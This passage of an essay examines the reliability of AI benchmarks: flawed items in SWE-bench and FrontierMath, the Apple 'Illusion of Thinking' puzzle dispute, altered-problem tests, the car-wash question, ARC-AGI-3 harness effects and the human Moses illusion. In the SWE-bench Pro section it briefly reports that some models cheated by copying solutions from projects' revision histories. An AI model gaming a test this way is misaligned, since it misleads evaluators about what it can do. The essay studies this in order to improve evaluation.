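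SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the bug, and it succeeds if its repair passes tests it cannot see. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details missing from the bug report. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One report described a single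 bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the set, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not in the report, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. A faulty question can therefore also raise a score if the answer was in the model's training data.

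OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests, because that makes its own model's failures look better, but doing so also meant admitting that its engineers had missed many flaws in 2024. A more serious limitation is that it chose problems that o3 tended to fail. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find tests that accept bad repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 being judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, and they judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. The true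 figure could be higher, since the other 445 tasks did not get the same close review.

Models don't always fail the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so the faults can push a score in either direction. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agents and researcher identified. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also cheated. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' revision histories.

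FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It had earlier reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If the earlier sample was typical, the second reviewers had missed about seven in every eight problems that needed to be corrected or removed.

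Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same, which would be expected if all the models had been failing the same faulty problems. Epoch AI's admission of errors in its own test is more credible because it had good reason to hope for fewer. But OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and every developer benefits from higher scores.

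### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that became famous partly for its faulty questions. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of varying size. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their length limit. The researchers suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

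In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. With two pairs and a boat for two, the first actor crosses with her agent, who rows back alone. The two agents then cross together, and the second actor's agent rows back to fetch her.

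The researchers used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs, and a three-person boat for puzzles with more. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has a solution only for up to five pairs, but they included puzzles with six or more and marked every response to them as a failure. A model that correctly said the task was impossible would have scored zero, although on AbstentionBench the same response would count as a success. A short program could have revealed the problem by searching every arrangement, because with six pairs there are twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which allows only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements.

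Lawsen (2025) pointed out the impossible puzzles within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen added that the models had failed these puzzles by "correctly recognizing" that they were unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so.

Lawsen's comment also argued that the models failed on Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of space to write the moves down. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

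The first version of this argument wrongly assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step, which would use up a limit of 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. Readers objected that models do not work this way. The comment also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move, but its formula used 10. In the corrected version, a model writes the list once, so eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and even twelve take only about 41,000. Lawsen conceded that the models had failed well before reaching the limit, and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. The only evidence was one output from someone's replication on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen later explained that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

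In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied convincingly to the objection about output limits. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that had merely cut its answer short to save space would have left a correct but incomplete list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that models never used up a budget of 30,000 tokens on the puzzle.

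Their reply about River Crossing was less direct and did not plainly say that the puzzles with six or more pairs had been impossible. They dropped those puzzles, explaining that they need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the problem. They also noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings to solve. The flaw in the larger puzzles does not explain those failures.

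Another model did much better. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings, and no actor ever leaves their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, the pairs have to separate, and few sequences work. The original failures with three pairs therefore show a weakness of the models that Apple tested, but not a limit on reasoning models in general.

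Later tests give more support to the reported collapse on Tower of Hanoi. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that output length could not matter, it still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight disks or more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5 Pro, also reports a sharp collapse on this puzzle once the solution becomes too long.

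A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can collapse sharply as disks are added, even if the model has not suddenly stopped reasoning. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks' labels scrambled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were building up. This is good evidence for the explanation, though another cause could produce a similar curve.

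Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that the models failed because their tokens were sampled at random. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature 0, and slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make small errors without it.

Telling the models how to solve the puzzles did not help them either, which Shojaee and colleagues found especially surprising. The result makes sense if the models already knew the method but had trouble carrying it out. In a small number of trials, Lawsen had asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Such programs are common in textbooks, so this shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

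Pushkin and Abbé, of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, examined this gap between knowing and doing more closely in *LEAD* (2026). They included the solution method in the prompt and had the model make each move in a separate request, with no record of earlier moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini never had an error rate above 8% on any step, so repeating each request and taking a vote could correct most errors. Voting failed on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides on a line. The model got most steps right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, so the majority vote on those steps was wrong.

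o4-mini did better when Pushkin and Abbé had it work out several moves ahead at uncertain steps. It then solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces of each colour, which take 195 moves. The models in Apple's original study had collapsed at about four pieces of each colour, or 24 moves, but they had to produce the whole solution in one response. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Apple's. Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of dependent steps in one response without tools, even when they knew the method.

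### Telling a faulty question from a hard one

The most direct check is to have another expert solve the question without seeing the official answer, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Reviewers who read the official solution instead can work faster, but they may make the same mistake as its author. Expert review also has a poor record. Three engineers had approved each flawed problem in SWE-bench Verified, and FrontierMath's second reviewers found only a small part of what later needed correcting.

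It takes less work to look for questions on which several strong models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. If a question has many possible wrong answers, models are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and three models each answer such questions correctly 60% of the time, independently. All three will be correct on about 11 of the 50. If their mistakes on the other 950 questions are unrelated, they will hardly ever agree on a wrong answer, so nearly every question this method flags will be faulty.

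But models learn from much the same text and can share a misconception. If this makes all three give the same wrong answer to 2% of the sound questions, the method will flag 19 of those too, and they will make up most of the 30 flagged questions. Agreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but it isn't enough to justify changing the key. Using models from different developers helps, because Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps of Checkers Jumping, while repeated answers from one model tended to contain the same mistake. The method also misses every faulty question that the models cannot solve, and any whose wrong key they have memorised.

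Mathematicians can avoid relying on anyone's judgement of a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. But a person or model must first translate the problem into Lean, and the computer checks the proof only against that translation. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problems in a collection of open mathematical questions, and warned that its translations might contain errors. If a translation leaves out a condition, a correct proof may answer a different and much easier question. Most questions in biology or law have no such translation.

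Even when a program can check answers, someone has to use it to check the question too. Apple's simulator could verify every river crossing a model proposed, but no one had used a program to find out whether six pairs could get across.

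## Questions unlike the training data

Even a question with a correct answer key can reveal little about what a model understands if the question appeared in its training data. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, therefore wanted questions whose answers no machine could look up. One of his examples was whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase.

Levesque's *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) argued that the science of AI should examine how a system produces its behaviour, because "cheap tricks" can imitate intelligence well. Levesque gave the example question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Hardly anyone has had reason to write about crocodiles in steeplechases, so a program can't find the answer by searching text. A person can work it out, because the horses in a steeplechase jump over fences and a crocodile's legs are too short to do so.

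A program could still answer some of these questions correctly by assuming that anything it finds no evidence for doesn't happen. But it would also answer no when asked whether a gazelle could run a steeplechase, and a gazelle could probably clear the fences. Levesque preferred questions that come in pairs, where changing one word changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

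The weakness of Levesque's argument is that a program can do something other than look up an answer or think as a person does. A language model's training text covers crocodiles' legs and steeplechase fences separately, and the model may combine the two. He might have accepted this as thinking if the model used the facts as a person would. But the model could also answer no because words about crocodiles rarely appear with words about jumping, and a tester can't tell from the "no" alone which happened. The tester could find out more by asking whether a crocodile could manage the course if the fences were two centimetres high.

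### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from statistics. If a developer trains a program on photographs of cats taken in daylight, another daylight photograph is in-distribution and a photograph taken at night is out-of-distribution. The distinction is clear in this example because the training photographs are easy to describe. A language model's training text is much harder to describe. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read without a break, and did not publish the text.

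Even with the full text, searching for a question's exact wording would reveal little about how unusual the question is, because most newly written questions don't appear in the training text word for word. If each of ten words in a question could be any of 100 plausible words, there are 10²⁰ possible questions, millions of times the number of tokens in Llama's training text. "What is 48,173 plus 20,968?" may well be absent, even though it is an ordinary addition question. It is more useful to ask whether the *kind* of question is new, and people who call a question out-of-distribution may mean three different things.

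People who say a question is unlike the training data may mean that it has *new content*, such as the grammar of a language invented last week. They may mean that it has *rare wording*, so the task is familiar but the string of words in the question or answer is improbable. Or they may mean that it is a familiar problem with a *changed condition*. In an old riddle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong two together. If the farmer has only a goat, the answer is to row across once, but a model that follows the old riddle may answer with several crossings.

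Being unlike the training data in these ways doesn't make a question difficult. The farmer with one goat has an easier problem than the farmer in the riddle. If "dax" means dog in an invented language and doubling a word makes it plural, anyone can work out the word for dogs. In contrast, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is extremely hard to prove, although thousands of pages discuss it.

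A question can be out-of-distribution without being adversarially selected. For example, a tester can write 100 questions about an invented language without trying any of them on a model. SimpleQA's questions, by contrast, are ordinary factual ones that were kept because a model had got them wrong. Davis suspected that GPT-3 separated the usual from the unusual, but "unusual" could refer to content or to wording, which may be one reason his small test was hard to interpret.

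### Altering a familiar problem

Researchers can take a task that models do well and change it slightly, which avoids having to search the training text. A model that learned a general method should do about as well on the new version, while one that memorised answers or relies on habits suited to the usual version should do worse.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) altered the usual rules of 11 tasks. For example, they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, and had models add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry, and 27 + 62 is 100. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 89. To check whether the models understood the altered rules, the researchers also asked simple questions about them, such as which number comes after a given one.

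GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in the other bases, though still far better than guessing. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This difference is the most informative result, because the rule for carrying is equally simple in every base.

*Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023), tests language models on rare wording. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. In 2024 the researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy was far higher but still ranged from 92% for the most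 probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) changed one detail at a time in stories about what people believe. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 correctly predicted she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe it contained chocolate. He tried only a handful of changes on one model, so his test shows that GPT-3.5's success was fragile but doesn't show how often it would fail.

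Kosinski's published study (2024) used a stricter test with 40 tasks. Each task had eight versions of a story, some with a character who knew the truth, and a model passed the task only if it got all eight right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks. If its errors were independent, it would need about 96% accuracy on single stories to reach that score (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75), so Ullman's objection was much weaker against GPT-4.

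*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the same method to school mathematics. The researchers turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored a few points lower on the new versions than on the originals, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both.

GPT-4o did much worse when problems included an extra clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63% on problems of this kind. An early version of o1 scored 77%, down from 93% on the versions with new numbers.

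### What a lower score shows

A lower score on altered problems doesn't always mean that a model had memorised the originals. People who add fluently in base 10 would also be slow and make mistakes in base 9, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand addition. Practice makes a procedure more reliable, and a model has had far more practice in base 10. A person would probably get most of the base 9 sums right with enough time, so the fairest comparison also gives the model time to work through them, which reasoning models now have.

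Altering a problem can also make it harder or less clear. Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the losses in *GSM-Symbolic* were within the range of chance, and that the new problems may have used larger numbers than the originals. The clause about small kiwis could mislead even a pupil who can add. Readers usually and sensibly assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason, so the pupil might wrongly guess that the small ones don't count.

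The size of the drop also matters. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 85%, and that memorised answers don't help on the altered problems. The model must then have solved 85% of them some other way, so memorisation could explain at most a small part of its original score. The drop shows that the original score overstated how well the model would do on unfamiliar versions, but it doesn't prove that the model can't reason.

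The fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 51% to 13% is much harder to dismiss, because the probable and improbable messages use the same cipher. The messages might still differ in length and spelling, but neither difference seems likely to cut accuracy to about a quarter. Even so, GPT-4 could not have decoded 13% of the improbable messages by guessing, so it must have had some ability to apply the rule.

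Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies. Much of the more recent evidence comes from altered everyday problems, one of which began as a joke.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there too. In *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, a report for a Taiwanese news site, 柯 (2026) described an exchange in which ChatGPT added that driving might get the car dirty on the way. Papers usually trace the question to a Mastodon post of 15 February, but this report described it as a worldwide sensation on 13 February.

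The car wash question has a correct direct answer, unlike the questions put to GPT-3 about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge. It is a familiar problem with a changed condition, since a short distance is normally a good reason to walk. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the failures as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while others blamed an unclear question.

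Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports the first large test. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. The share of correct answers hardly changed, from 21% on the single try to 20% over the 530 repeats, so the results "got worse", as Wunderlich put it, only in the sense that passing now took ten correct answers instead of one.

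A survey firm put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by his own results it beats only 46, because the other seven were right at least eight times out of ten.

A correct choice on its own is weak evidence of understanding, as the models' reasons show. On the single try, Perplexity's model Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, Sonar gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash, but still chose "walk".

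Added instructions can greatly change the result. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. With no added instructions, it was wrong on all 20 tries. When the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right on 17 of 20. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt of this kind worked 100 times out of 100 on the newer Sonnet 4.6, but 0 times out of 20 when placed inside one longer prompt and 6 times out of 20 inside another.

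### Removing the reason to drive

The right answer in all these tests is "drive", so a model that always recommends driving would get full marks. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also considers a person who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card. That person should walk. A model has taken the need for the car into account only if it changes its answer when that need disappears.

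The researchers first compared the probabilities that seven models with public weights gave to "walk" and "drive" for a trip to a car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model understood that the car had to be at the car wash, its preference for driving there should not depend on distance. But every model's preference changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car made driving more probable by a roughly constant amount. In six models this amount was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

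The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance when the car was needed, though the strength of that preference also changed with distance. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its odds were only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. The need for the car divided its odds of walking by about 12 on average, which made them about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. It chose correctly because its preference for walking short distances was weak. In Wunderlich's test, which also had the model write a reason, it was right only once in ten tries.

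Li and colleagues then built a set of 100 scenarios called CORE-100. Each has a version with an unstated requirement and a version without it, and the two differ by at most two words in length. In one pair, the only change is from a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version before any model saw it, and the researchers kept only pairs for which they largely agreed. The main score is:

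S = p(requirement applies) − p(requirement removed)

Here p is the share of answers that choose the option suited to the requirement, such as driving. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0. The score works like a hit rate minus a false alarm rate.

| | Chooses it when the requirement applies | Chooses it when the requirement is removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
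| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models in the first column but fourth on S. All ten models acted on a requirement that wasn't there more often than they made the famous mistake of missing one that was. The figures for people overstate how well they do, because the researchers used the same judgements to choose the scenarios.

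The original weakness remained in July 2026, when the researchers collected these answers. Across the ten models, 73% of choices were correct when an object had to be at the destination, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every scenario of this kind right, so not all current models have this weakness.

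The paired scenarios also cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved S, by 0.041. A fourth prompt had models imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's score barely changed when a requirement applied, but the model wrongly acted on a requirement 31 percentage points more often when there was none. Jo tested only the version in which driving is correct, so the improvement he found could partly reflect a greater tendency to say "drive".

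Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to scenarios from which they had removed the hidden requirement. When they gave GPT-5.4 that requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no such errors when it saw only the question, the correct choice and the model's answer.

### Everyday tasks that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same failure but tests unanswerable questions. Its question set, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The requests include numbers that can prompt a calculation, much like the small kiwis in *GSM-Symbolic*. The right response is to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan.

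Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, answering 54.8% of the questions correctly, and eight models scored below 30%. The researchers tested draft questions on a strong model. When it detected the problem in a question, another model rewrote the question to hide the problem better. The researchers kept the versions that caused failures, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

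The results are more useful for showing what happens when a model identifies the problem. GLM-5.1 identified it and declined to comply in 27.1% of cases, but identified it and complied anyway in 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and complied anyway in only 13.5%. The models also did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

When the researchers asked about the relevant facts without the misleading task, the models usually supplied them. The researchers conclude that the models had the competence and failed to use it. This is plausible, but asking directly whether a slotted spoon can hold water also draws attention to the spoon. The models may be able to state the fact when asked but be unable to identify it as relevant without that help.

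### How a published question stops being new

A trick question loses much of its value once it becomes famous. Articles about it give the answer and may end up in the training text of later models. Developers may also write similar examples for instruction tuning. A model that searches the web can find the answer without further training. When Opper, the company that ran the 53-model test, put a version of the car-wash question to Sonar Pro, the model chose to take the car and mentioned "the AI car wash test" in its answer, with citations.

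Such leakage is easier to suspect than to prove, as the economist Gary Smith found in 2022. In January he asked GPT-3, "Is it safe to walk downstairs backwards if I close my eyes?" One of its four answers was that there was nothing to worry about, and another was that it depended on whether he had a TV. When he asked again in March, it gave the same sensible answer twice, that he shouldn't do it. Smith had read that contractors helped train InstructGPT, and he concluded that they were correcting answers by hand.

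Some answers changed overnight. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3's first answer was that it depended on the situation. The next day, its answer was to use a match. But another user who asked the campfire question several times in a row got both good and bad answers, so a single improvement like this may be luck.

OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model at the end of January, so general training could explain why the answers improved between January and March, even if no one had seen Smith's questions. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overnight changes, because the answers to several of his questions improved on the same day. An unannounced update or a change of settings could have caused this.

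A question can become famous without models learning its answer. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking over driving. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving the one time Opper asked it, but that answer could have come from reasoning or from training on articles about the question.

New versions of a question help distinguish the two. A model that has learned only the published answer might fail when the destination is a tyre shop. It might also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, because its training text links car washes with the answer "drive". Li and colleagues acknowledge that publicity may have raised scores on scenarios where driving is correct, but their paired score partly corrects for this. The correction will stop working once someone publishes enough of the pairs for models to learn those too.

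### ARC-AGI-3

Another solution is to keep the questions secret and give each one its own rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Models can practise on 25 public games, but the main score comes from games that the organisers do not publish.

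The score depends on how few actions a model needs, so trying everything at random leads to a low score. To set a standard, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve every game, though no single person necessarily solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

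ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to new content than any of the altered problems, but its format is familiar. Developers can study the public games and train models on similar ones. The particular set of rules should be new, and a model can't memorise those rules if the games stay secret.

A model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

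GPT-6 Astra produced an even larger gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the unpublished games under two set-ups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
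|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The games were equally unfamiliar to the model in both columns, so novelty can't explain the difference. Much of the model's apparent difficulty with new rules came from failing to remember what it had already worked out.

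Which score is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and thinks a future AI as general as a person should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, which are more relevant to someone deciding whether to use those products. The adapter is also closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

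OpenAI announced Astra's score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although that score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months on games that neither model should have seen.

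ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A model that learns such games faster than most people could still recommend walking to the tyre shop.

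## How people answer the same kinds of question

Hofstadter assumed that anyone who has the concepts in an absurd question will notice that it is absurd. Psychologists have tested this assumption on people since about 1980, and it often fails. Adults who know the story of Noah readily say how many animals Moses took on the ark, and young children will say whether a jumper is angrier than a tree.

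### The Moses illusion

In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The right response is to object, because in the Bible Noah took the animals. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that across four questions of this kind, people answered as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time, even though they knew the correct facts and the researchers had told them some questions might be unanswerable. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*.

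The Moses illusion also occurs with facts that have nothing to do with the Bible. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, give the example of readers who see no problem when the Atlantic is called the largest ocean, then show that they know it is the Pacific. How often people miss the error depends heavily on the task and the wording. A table in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) lists rates from 9% to 52% in studies published between 1981 and 2001. The false word also has to be close to the true one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

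Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people were just being careless. In two experiments, 613 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted like the one about Moses. Every question had an option for questions that can't be answered and a "don't know" option, which carried no penalty. Some students won 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each error, while others received only a flat fee.

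| Money at stake per question | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Hit rate | False alarm rate | "Don't know" to distorted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 11% | 9% |
| 15 cents | 41% | 45% | 11% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 39% | 46% | 11% | 12% |

The money made students more cautious but hardly better at spotting distorted questions. In an earlier experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach had also tested whether people missed the distortions because they didn't know the facts. Afterwards, they asked participants for the fact behind each question, such as who took the animals on the ark. Excluding the questions for which participants didn't know the fact lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

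The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative. A person might therefore notice the name Moses, assume that the experimenter meant Noah, and politely answer the intended question. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe a test of this idea in which Reder and a colleague told some people to catch errors and others to ignore them and answer the intended question. If people noticed the errors anyway, catching them should have been easier than ignoring them, which takes an extra step. But the people told to ignore errors responded faster and made fewer mistakes.

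Kamas and colleagues also rule out two other explanations. People do not skip the wrong name, since they spend at least as long reading it when they miss the error as when they catch it. They also do not have trouble remembering the facts, because studying "Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark" beforehand did not help them catch more errors. The remaining explanation is *partial matching*, in which people compare a question with what they remember but accept a rough fit. Moses fits well enough because he is also an Old Testament figure, but Nixon does not.

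Partial matching is useful because people seldom ask about a fact in exactly the words in which someone else learned it, but it also makes the illusion hard to remove. When Kamas and colleagues had students study the facts with the key name in capitals ("NOAH"), the illusion rate was 24%, compared with 33% when the answer was in capitals ("TWO"). But the students who had studied "NOAH" also rejected slightly more sound questions, and there was no reliable difference in how well the students told distorted questions from sound ones. The capitals had mainly changed how willing they were to object. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off, in which a hard-to-read font helped people notice distorted questions but lowered the share of correct answers to a sound one.

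### Children and silly questions

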